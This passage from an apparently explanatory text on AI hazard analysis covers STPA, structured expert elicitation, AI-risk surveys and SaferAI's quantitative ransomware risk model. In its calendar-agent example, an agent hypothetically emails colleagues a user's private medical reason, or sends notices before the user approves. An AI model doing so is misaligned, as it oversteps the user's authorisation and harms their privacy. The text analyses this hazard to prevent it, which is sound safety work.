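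The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe control actions could occur. Suppose an aircraft lands and the automatic brakes don't come on. The brake controller may have broken down, or its program may be too slow. Its process model may also be wrong. On a wet runway the wheels can slide without turning properly, so the controller receives a low wheel speed and treats the aircraft as still airborne. The team also looks for cases in which the command is correct but has no effect, such as when the brakes come on but the aircraft keeps sliding. To include security, the team considers how an attacker could forge or block each signal.

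Engineers then turn the scenarios into requirements. After the wet-runway case, for example, they might require the controller to recognise a landing even when the wheels are barely turning. They can do all this while the design is still a rough drawing, when changes are much cheaper and nobody has yet chosen the parts that an FMEA worksheet would list.

### The calendar agent as a set of control loops

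Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to determine what their calendar agent must and must not do. They first identify the stakeholders, who include the user and, less directly, the other people invited to an event. They then list what each group values and define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing that a meeting has changed. Finally, the team looks for behaviour that could cause each loss and decides which losses are important enough to address.

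Two requirements come out of this:

- Notification emails may include only the essential details of an event, which are its time, location, title and description. They must not include private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- Whenever the agent updates an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

The calendar agent was so hard to analyse part by part without the rule that the first requirement supplies. Doshi and colleagues derive this requirement by asking what the user stands to lose, before they consider how any tool could fail. Somebody still has to think of privacy, but most people find it easier to say what they would hate to happen than to predict what a language model will add to an email.

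Their brief account goes from losses and behaviour to requirements, leaving out the control structure and the four types of unsafe control action. The rest of this example shows how an analyst might fill in those steps.

The user is at the top of the control structure and gives the agent instructions. Below the user, the agent changes the calendar with `update_event` and contacts attendees with `send_email`. The calendar provides feedback through `list_events`, and the agent reports back to the user in the conversation. This structure makes two gaps easy to see. The first is that the user approves the new meeting time but doesn't approve the email. The second is that the agent has no tool for reading replies, so if Bob writes back that he is busy at three o'clock, the agent won't find out unless his answer also appears in the calendar. A HAZOP team could have found the second gap by applying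 the guide word "no" to Bob's reply, but only if it had included the reply among the flows it examined.

The next step applies the four types to `send_email`.

| Type | Illustrative unsafe control action | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves a meeting and doesn't email Bob | Delay in hearing of the change |
| Given | The agent emails Bob with the medical reason for the change when the user hasn't authorised it | Leak of private information |
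| Badly timed | The agent emails Bob the new time before the user has agreed to it | Bob rearranges his day for nothing |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because sending an email is a single act | None |

The third row doesn't match either of the losses from Doshi and colleagues. Bob hears about the change promptly and nothing private leaks, but he still wastes part of his day. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to treat such a mismatch as a sign that the original list may be incomplete. The team could add "attendees receive wrong information" and consider what else might cause it.

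Otherwise, the table looks much like the HAZOP table for the same email. "Given" is also as open-ended as the guide word "as well as". The more important difference is in the last step, where the analyst works out why the agent would send Bob the medical reason. There are several possible scenarios:

- The calendar returns the title of the appointment with nothing to mark it as private.
- The model has learned from its training that polite people explain why they are moving a meeting.
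- The user's "yes" to the new time also counts, in effect, as permission to explain it.

Each scenario suggests a different requirement. The calendar could label private events, the agent could use a standard message with no room for an explanation, or the user could approve the text separately. Requiring approval may conflict with the duty to notify attendees promptly, because a user in a meeting can't approve anything. The team should settle such conflicts before it tries to enforce the requirements.

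The first requirement applies only to notification emails, so it doesn't block the fault tree's other route, through the description of the work meeting. An analyst using STPA would find this route by also applying the "given" type to `update_event`. A full analysis would therefore go beyond these two requirements and cover every command.

### PHASE and three AI systems

STPA was developed around aircraft and other machinery, and AI systems differ from these in ways that could make it unsuitable. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems that use different kinds of machine learning to test whether it was suitable. They then wrote a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

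Their first case was a warning system from the Netherlands that uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to predict sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A doctor makes the final decision. The second system, from Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no person in the loop. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through feedback. In the third case, artists use text-to-image models to draw storyboards for videos.

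The researchers gathered information differently in each case. For the sepsis warning, the lead author had a preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper about the project. For the insulin system, she met two reinforcement learning researchers every month for eight months. For storyboarding, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and people involved in developing the models. She then carried out the STPA steps. She checked the hazards against existing research and with specialists, and her co-authors reviewed the results.

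The steps carried over, but most needed some adaptation, starting with the losses. Besides death or injury, Rismani and colleagues included poor performance and what they call sociotechnical harms, which affect people's rights, relationships or place in society. For the sepsis warning, the losses included a baby's death, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of patients' privacy. The storyboarding list had no physical injuries but included the loss of creativity, diversity and accessibility.

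Rismani and colleagues also moved the system's boundaries to cover the work of building and using the model, because developers choose the data, tests and filters but have little direct control over what a model learns from the data. They drew three boundaries and three control diagrams for each case. These boundaries let them include the people who collect data or set a filter's threshold, who can be asked to change what they do.

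The paper's most useful observation is that a hospital's rules determine whether the sepsis program advises doctors or effectively controls them. If doctors must act on its warnings, the program controls them in effect, even though its makers call it decision support. A false alarm is then harder to stop than in a hospital where doctors are free to ignore the warning. The software is identical in both hospitals, so an analyst who examined only the model's accuracy would miss the difference.

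Finding unsafe control actions needed the fewest changes. Some of these actions were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump not delivering the required dose. Others came from poor design or misuse, such as a filter threshold that lets harmful images through, or from poor coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. The researchers added changes in the system's capabilities to the loss scenarios. The capabilities of older machinery stay more or less fixed, but retraining, an update or a new use may make the assumptions behind an AI system's existing safeguards outdated.

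Rismani and colleagues claim that this approach lets analysts find hazards that arise from the whole system, include social causes and harms, trace a harm to someone able to reduce it, and revise the analysis as the system changes. To trace a harm in the sepsis case, where the warning contributes to a wrong diagnosis, an analyst can ask whether the data team left out relevant cases, the developers trained the model badly, or the doctor misunderstood the alarm. The cause may be a combination, such as a gap in the data that a better-trained doctor would have noticed.

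The study shows that a trained analyst can apply STPA to AI systems and produce sensible results. It is weaker evidence of STPA's benefits, because the researchers who did the analyses also wrote the guideline and judged its usefulness, and no second team analysed the same systems independently. Checking the hazards against existing research can confirm that they are plausible, but it can't show how many are missing. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst's values affect the result and that three cases can't represent all of AI. None of the cases involved an agent that plans its own work, so the study didn't test STPA on a system like the calendar agent.

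*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined the most capable general-purpose models and also concluded that STPA can identify causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is the labour. Rismani and colleagues accept that the method takes time and expertise, and that companies without a commitment to safety are unlikely to provide either. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis earlier would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. That seems worthwhile for Google. A small team that built a calendar agent in a week could not spend five months analysing it, although an agent with three tools should take far less time to analyse.

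Leveson replies that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than the standard techniques, particularly once people had training and experience, but she says its cost still needs to be compared with HAZOP's. She developed the method, so comparative trials by other people should carry more weight than her assessment. A better reply for small teams is that Leveson and Thomas require only one controller, one command and one controlled process to start, and a team can add detail where the first pass finds problems. They also link every finding to a hazard and a loss, so a team that adds a fourth tool can see which earlier results it needs to revisit.

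Another objection is that the results depend on how the analyst draws the system. Two analysts may disagree about whether a sepsis warning controls a doctor or only informs one. Leveson and Thomas reply that mislabeling usually has little effect on the results. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it when looking for unsafe commands, but should find the same danger later when looking for missing or delayed feedback.

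That answers the objection about mislabelled arrows, but it doesn't help with missing ones. Bob's assistant may read his email, or his company may forward it automatically to a shared inbox. If the control structure ends at Bob, the analysis won't include either possibility, however carefully the team completes the table. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. This should help, though it adds work.

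An engineer can look up the variables that make up a brake controller's process model and see which one was wrong, but nobody can inspect a language model in the same way to find out what it has inferred about Bob's right to know. A scenario that attributes the leak to a faulty process model is therefore partly a guess, and so is any remedy that depends on correcting it. Requirements on the agent's surroundings, such as withholding the title of the appointment, are safer because they work whatever the reason for the model's mistake.

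STPA can also give a team a long list of findings without ranking them. Its third step includes dangerous commands however unlikely they are, and even when a safeguard against them already exists, because the safeguard may not work. Leveson and Thomas reply that stakeholders can rank the losses, and that every finding takes its priority from the losses it could cause. In the calendar example, this puts a leaked diagnosis above a late email. But it doesn't help a team choose between ten ways of leaking the diagnosis, some of which might happen weekly and others almost never. A guide to STPA from VTT, Finland's technical research centre, includes an extension for prioritising results, which suggests that users wanted more than the basic version provides.

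The omission of likelihood is deliberate. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by probability and severity. She and Thomas argue that neither software nor people behave randomly enough for failure probabilities to make sense, and that humans are bad at estimating how likely rare events are. They have seen projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there was a reasonable way for them to occur. In one example they give, an aircraft battery's manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight-hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

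These are good reasons to distrust a low probability that someone guessed early in a project, but weaker reasons to have no probabilities at all. A team with one week and 40 scenarios will judge which ones are likely even if the method doesn't include likelihood, and other people can challenge that judgement if it is written down. STPA seems most useful for deciding which scenarios belong on the list, and a team may need another method to decide how much to spend on each one.

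The hardest disagreements are about the losses. Everyone agrees that an aircraft shouldn't crash, but as Rismani and colleagues point out, people disagree much more about the harms of AI and which of them are acceptable. An artist may see a storyboarding tool as a threat to creativity, while a film student who can't draw may see it as a way to take part. Even the calendar agent can raise such a conflict, because the user wants privacy and Bob may want to know why his meeting keeps moving.

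Rismani and colleagues reply that writing down the losses first makes this disagreement visible. An analyst can still leave out a harm, but others can notice and object. This is an advantage over a worksheet that starts with components, where nobody may notice that the team never discussed privacy. However, it helps only if the people who would object see the list, and the four steps don't include a way to settle the argument when they object.

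## Asking a panel of experts

An STPA team has to agree on the losses and decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. It has no accident record to consult, so it must rely on people who know how such systems behave, how attackers work or how a leaked secret harms its owner. Many of those people have never written down what they know.

Suppose the calendar agent's developer consults an adviser to victims of domestic violence. The adviser might notice that the agent emails a meeting's new details to everyone invited, which could include a violent former partner. The requirements from Doshi and colleagues wouldn't prevent this, because they allow the email to include the meeting's location and require the agent to notify every attendee. The worksheets for the same agent also omit this hazard, since an engineer is unlikely to know how stalkers find people.

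The developer could consult experts informally, but groups often use their members' knowledge badly, which is the argument for a more formal procedure. Junior people defer to senior ones, members drift towards what the majority seems to think, and two people may disagree only because they understood the question differently. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries for assessing catastrophic risks from AI. They strongly recommended the Delphi technique, partly because it combines different viewpoints and lets people take part anonymously. They gave system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) their weakest endorsement, "encouraged". They also warned that these techniques would not be sufficient without tests of the models themselves.

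### How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study is a survey in rounds. The organisers start by writing a question that everyone will understand in the same way. For example, they might ask, "If the agent moves 100 work meetings because of medical appointments, how many of its emails will tell a colleague that the appointment was medical?" The question "Will the agent reveal private information?" is too vague.

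The organisers then recruit people with different kinds of relevant knowledge. Each person answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers remove the names, compile the answers and reasons, and send them to everyone. In the next round, people can revise their answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

A hypothetical panel has three members. In the first round, a software engineer answers 1, because the user only asked the agent to move the meeting. A privacy researcher answers 5. A professional tester of office assistants answers 70, but her reasons show that she is counting emails that mention only "a personal appointment". The organisers clarify the question and she lowers her answer to 40, explaining that the models she tests tend to give reasons. The other two read her explanation and keep their answers.

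The second round has removed a misunderstanding and left a real disagreement. The developer could settle this disagreement without a panel by running the agent on 100 invented calendars and counting the leaks. A panel is more useful for questions this test can't answer, such as how often people will put medical appointments in a work calendar or how much a leak would hurt them.

### Workshops and test questions

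In a facilitated workshop, such as a HAZOP meeting, the experts talk to each other directly. The adviser can explain how a stalker might use the email, an engineer can ask whether hiding the location would help, and they may find a hazard that nobody would have thought to put in a survey. A workshop can also finish in a day, whereas Delphi rounds often take weeks.

The drawback is that people in the same room are again influenced by status and conformity. The group may follow whoever sounds most certain, although *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. A good facilitator can draw out the quieter members. *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model* recommends making everyone's role clear, especially when someone has more than one. A product manager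 who wants to release the agent next week shouldn't also run the discussion of whether it is safe.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines features of both methods. Experts study the question and make their own estimates, discuss the reasons for their differences, and then estimate again in private. They give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and then a best guess, because thinking about the extremes first tends to reduce overconfidence. The organisers combine the final answers with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) argue in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that structure improves judgements, but that few organisations use it because they have seen few practical examples. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the protocol to obtain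 inputs for numerical models of AI risk.

These procedures usually give every expert an equal say, but Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers mix the questions they care about with test questions from the same field, whose answers they know or will soon learn. Experts give a central estimate and a range for each question.

*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which examines a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes a model that gives experts' answers two scores. One measures statistical accuracy. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 test questions, about 18 of the true values should fall inside them, and an expert who captures only nine is badly overconfident. The other measures how informative the ranges are, because an expert who always answers "between 0% and 100%" will never be wrong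 but won't help anyone make a decision.

Weighting experts by how well they answer test questions seems fairer than counting a lucky guesser and a careful specialist equally, but suitable questions are hard to find. Organisers can ask a food safety expert to estimate last year's infections in a country and check the answer against records, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. They could ask experts to predict the results of forthcoming AI experiments, though someone who does this well may not be good at predicting an epidemic.

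### Combining the answers

After the last round, the calendar panel's estimates were 1%, 5% and 40%. A developer who wants a single figure has several ways to get one.

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6.6% |

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by three, and the median is the middle one. For the last rule, the developer converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives about 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is about 0.071, and converting that back into a probability gives 6.6%.

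The choice of rule can determine which safeguard the developer uses. If the developer requires users to approve every email when the chance of a leak exceeds 10%, users must give approval under the mean but not under the other two rules.

There are good arguments for using the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds. If the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right figure, the overall chance of a leak is the mean. But the mean depends heavily on the highest answer, so one alarmist can raise it. The geometric mean of the odds is more sensitive to answers close to zero. If the engineer changed his answer from 1% to 0.01%, the mean would barely move, but the geometric mean of the odds would give only 1.5%. The median would stay at 5% because it ignores how extreme the other answers are, even when an expert with an extreme answer knows something the others don't.

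Performance weights would produce another result. If the tester did best on the test questions and received half the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two experts, the weighted mean would be 21.5%. The developer should choose the rule for combining estimates before seeing the answers. It should also publish the individual estimates alongside the result, because a reader who sees only "15%" can't tell that none of the three experts gave that estimate.

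### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025.

The researchers found participants through a database of specialists, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited through the database or recommendations, where the researchers could track responses, 163 completed the survey. The whole panel had 272 participants, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Most participants (79%) came from Europe or North America, and only nine reported working at a frontier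 AI company.

The panel received a list of 24 kinds of risk and didn't have to search for hazards. Other researchers had condensed the list from 1,725 entries in 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

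| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
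| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specifically for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

In the business-as-usual scenario, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

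| Risk | Raters | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a model's misaligned goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. The five severity scores are so close that their order means little.

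With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and no risk fell below 5%. The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers described the mitigations only briefly, and different experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers also didn't ask which safeguards would work, so a government could use the study to choose which risk to address but not how to address it.

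The experts also rated users and the general public as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose models and governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible. They rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. For these ratings, the researchers counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it (their supplement gives 50% for the second condition).

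No consensus test covered the probabilities of catastrophe, where the experts disagreed most. Most experts' overall severity scores clustered around "substantial", but the experts differed sharply on how likely the worst level was. The 10% figures are means, so a minority with very high estimates could have raised them considerably. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

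The experts' comments on AI pursuing its own goals show how deeply they disagreed. One expected models by 2030 to complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by themselves, which could allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought harm would come from human values built into a model rather than from the model's own goals. The paper doesn't report how much ratings changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether such exchanges changed anyone's mind. The researchers' published data may allow others to find out.

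Saeri and colleagues stress that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 20% predictions come true about one time in five, but nobody can check this for catastrophes that haven't happened. The researchers used 10% as a convenient reference point and acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below it.

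The scale groups very different harms together. A loss of $100 billion and the death of a million people both count as catastrophic, which works out at $100,000 per life. If two experts both gave "false information" a 15% chance of catastrophe, one may have been thinking of a financial crash and the other of civil war. A loss of $50 billion fits no category, because it is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The scale also did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers warn against reading the low rating for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant.

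The study also lacks a baseline. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause, not only AI. If they hardly changed, AI might just be involved in disasters that would have happened anyway. A panel member similarly asked whether the harm from kidney tests that work less well for some patients should include every death linked to the test, or only the deaths that the best alternative would have prevented. The answer could change a rating by a whole level.

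Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks this high as intolerable. That is true, but aviation engineers can check their estimates against millions of flights. The researchers also rule out combining the 18 risks into one probability, because the categories overlap and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

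The study is still useful as a record of what worried a large group of specialists and why. It gives a funder or regulator a reason to look closely at weapons and cyberattacks, and it shows where specialists disagree most. The maker of a calendar agent can't use it to judge whether "loss of privacy" is a serious problem in that product, because that depends on the agent's three tools and what it puts in its emails.

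### Judging one model

Developers have used outside experts to improve their tests of a single model. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Its staff gave the larger model further training to see whether someone could make it highly capable of helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Because repeating this work would have been expensive, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks and send structured recommendations.

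One of the reviewers was METR (2025), which tests AI models. Several of its recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline in all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought the ProtocolQA result could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as highly capable, a point that an average of the reviewers' probabilities would not have revealed.

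OpenAI took the reviews into account when it ran its experiments. It reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. An internal advisory group at OpenAI reviewed the testing and concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level. The reviewers clearly affected how OpenAI tested the model, but it is less clear whether they affected the decision to release it. The experts criticised tests and didn't have to agree on a probability, so this wasn't a Delphi study.

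A panel can also estimate what a particular test result would mean for real-world risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk, which makes the answers more useful for choosing safeguards.

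*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a similar approach for cyberattacks. Organisers showed security experts a hacking task and asked them to assume that it was the hardest one a model could solve. The experts estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with access to that model, given that the chance without it was 25%. A tester can find the hardest task that a new model solves and look up the experts' estimate for that task.

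Experts are scarce and expensive, especially those who understand both AI and the field where it might do harm. *Scalable Delphi* replaces the panel with five simulated experts, each a language model playing a different specialist. Their estimates of probabilities were close to the medians of human panels, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed more. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. However, their estimates sometimes implied that a model able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, which makes little sense.

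*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls work on simulated experts promising and recommends putting them through the same structured process as human experts. Simulated experts could give a small team a cheap first draft. But five copies of one model may share blind spots, and close agreement with a human panel is reassuring only if that panel was right.

### Choosing experts and checking their record

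The choice of panelists strongly influences the panel's answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their participants also rated only the subjects they knew, and someone who has studied cyberattacks for ten years may worry about them more than most people do. Research on long-range forecasts has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

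The researchers reply that a generalist may not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. They add that their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is weak support, because 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude too. The forecasting question they cite also concerns a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A more convincing remedy is to include both generalists and specialists and publish their answers separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done.

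Critics also accuse Delphi studies of producing false agreement. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* argues that Delphi studies and committees try to remove uncertainty by forcing experts to agree, whereas Cooke's model uses their uncertainty. Anonymity protects a panellist from pressure to defer to a famous colleague, but she can still see that her answer is far from everyone else's and change it to avoid looking foolish.

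The accusation is a fair warning about studies that stop only when everyone agrees, but it is unfair to the 272-expert study, which asked for full ranges of outcomes and reported that disagreement remained. Organisers can reduce the risk of conformity by fixing the number of rounds in advance, keeping the first answers, and asking anyone who changes an estimate which argument persuaded them. If nobody can name one, the experts probably converged because they felt pressure to conform.

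Experts have a poor record of predicting the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study, most participants did not expect a model to match the top virologists before 2030, but tests of o3 suggested that it had already done so in 2025. A panel that underestimates progress in this way may postpone a safeguard that is already needed.

Experts can underestimate how fast AI capabilities improve without also underestimating harm, since a model that does very well on a written test may not help a beginner much in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial that Active Site ran in mid-2025 to test whether language models improve people's practical laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and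 virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

The forecasts also moved much closer together after participants had seen the trial results and each other's answers. The trial results gave them new evidence, which is a better reason to converge than social pressure alone. But participants received the results and the answers at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the change.

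Organisers can try to improve accuracy by rewarding it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters debated first among themselves and then in groups with specialists, and could revise their forecasts after each debate. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers. This gives participants a reason to understand the other side, but someone can predict their peers' answers very well and still be wrong about the question itself.

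Developers could build their own record more quickly by asking the panel to predict the results before each round of testing, including how often the calendar agent will reveal a private appointment, and then scoring the predictions. After a few releases, they would know who tends to be overconfident and who notices problems early. They could then use the scores to decide how much weight to give each person on questions they cannot test.

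## The case for putting numbers on risk

Developers can only score a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If a panellist predicts that the calendar agent will reveal a private appointment in 5% of its emails, a test can show that she is wrong, whereas she could defend a prediction of "a significant risk of leaks" after almost any result. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, makes this criticism of verbal ratings in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts who predict that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten know they must revisit their estimates if recorded losses barely change, but those who predict a "significant" rise can leave theirs as they are.

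Verbal ratings also don't show how far apart two risks are, which matters to a developer that can add only one more safeguard. If a safeguard moves a risk from "high" to "medium", nobody can tell whether that is enough. Touzet and colleagues conclude that scenarios can't support real trade-offs without estimates, although estimates alone would miss much of the risk.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, write that assessors often test a selection of dangers without recording the assumptions behind their choice, and that a whole assessment can fail if one of those assumptions is wrong. That is a good reason to record assumptions, but a team can do so without numbers. The case for numbers is stronger when a team has to rank its findings.

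### The risk matrix

Many organisations compromise between words and numbers by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. An assessor puts each risk in a cell, and the cell determines how urgently someone must deal with it. The ratings of 2B and 1E for Codex came from a matrix like this. A matrix fits on one page, and a team can fill it in during a meeting.

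Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, set out the faults of the risk matrix in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The most damaging is that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one boundary between likelihood categories is at 10%, and one category of loss runs from $1 million to $10 million.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Likelihood category | Expected loss |
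|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $9 million | Lower | $810,000 |
| B | 11% | $1.1 million | Higher | $121,000 |

The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the amount, which gives the average loss per year over the long run. The matrix ranks B above A because both losses fall in the same category and B is in the higher likelihood category. But A's expected loss is almost seven times as large as B's. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $9 million has even more reason to deal with A first.

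Cox also objected that the cells are too coarse. A 90% chance of losing $9.9 million would share a cell with B, although its expected loss of $8.9 million is more than 70 times B's. The categories are ambiguous too. If a leaked diagnosis usually causes embarrassment but occasionally leads to someone losing a job, one assessor may rate the usual outcome and another the worst one.

These errors don't cancel out. Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more severe risks tend to be less likely. Many AI systems fit that pattern, with frequent small mistakes and rare disasters.

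Adding categories makes the errors smaller, but every boundary still separates some nearly equal risks. Multiplying likelihood by loss avoids this problem, as long as the team multiplies real amounts and not the 1-to-10 scores behind a risk priority number. But a team that knows the 9% likelihood and the $9 million loss can rank the risk without the matrix.

### SaferAI's method

SaferAI published a method for producing such amounts in December 2025. It has six steps:

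1. The team chooses scenarios. For cyberattacks, the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack came to 560. The team reduced them to nine, favouring scenarios that were realistic, had happened often and were likely to become worse with AI.
2. It breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It divides the chance of success further, into the stages that an attacker must complete.
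3. It estimates each quantity for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics and past cases. This is the baseline.
4. It picks a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. One of the benchmarks for cyberattacks is BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a range as well as a best guess.
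6. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The result of this procedure, called a Monte Carlo simulation, is a spread of possible yearly losses.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to the nine scenarios. In one of them, groups of about ten criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They also steal copies of the files and threaten to publish them. The baseline includes these estimates:

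| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

About 10% of attempts succeed. Multiplying the best guesses gives 10 × 200 × 0.1, or 200 successful attacks a year. Using both low values gives about eight, and using both high values gives 2,000. The simulation rarely draws two extreme values together, so most of its results fall well inside those limits. The yearly loss is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the damage from each.

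The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs depend heavily on judgement. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with about 700 criminals or gangs that use ransomware supplied by others. It assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, which left 80. It then kept the 40% that both lock and steal files, and the 29% of those that break in by the route in the scenario. That left about nine groups, which it rounded to ten.

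Published figures for the share of attacks that involve stolen data ranged from 30% to 96%, partly because they measured different things. If the team had used 96% for groups that both lock and steal files, it would have ended with 22 groups and more than doubled its risk estimate. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year. The team chose 200 because it put more weight on an estimate of how much work ten people can do.

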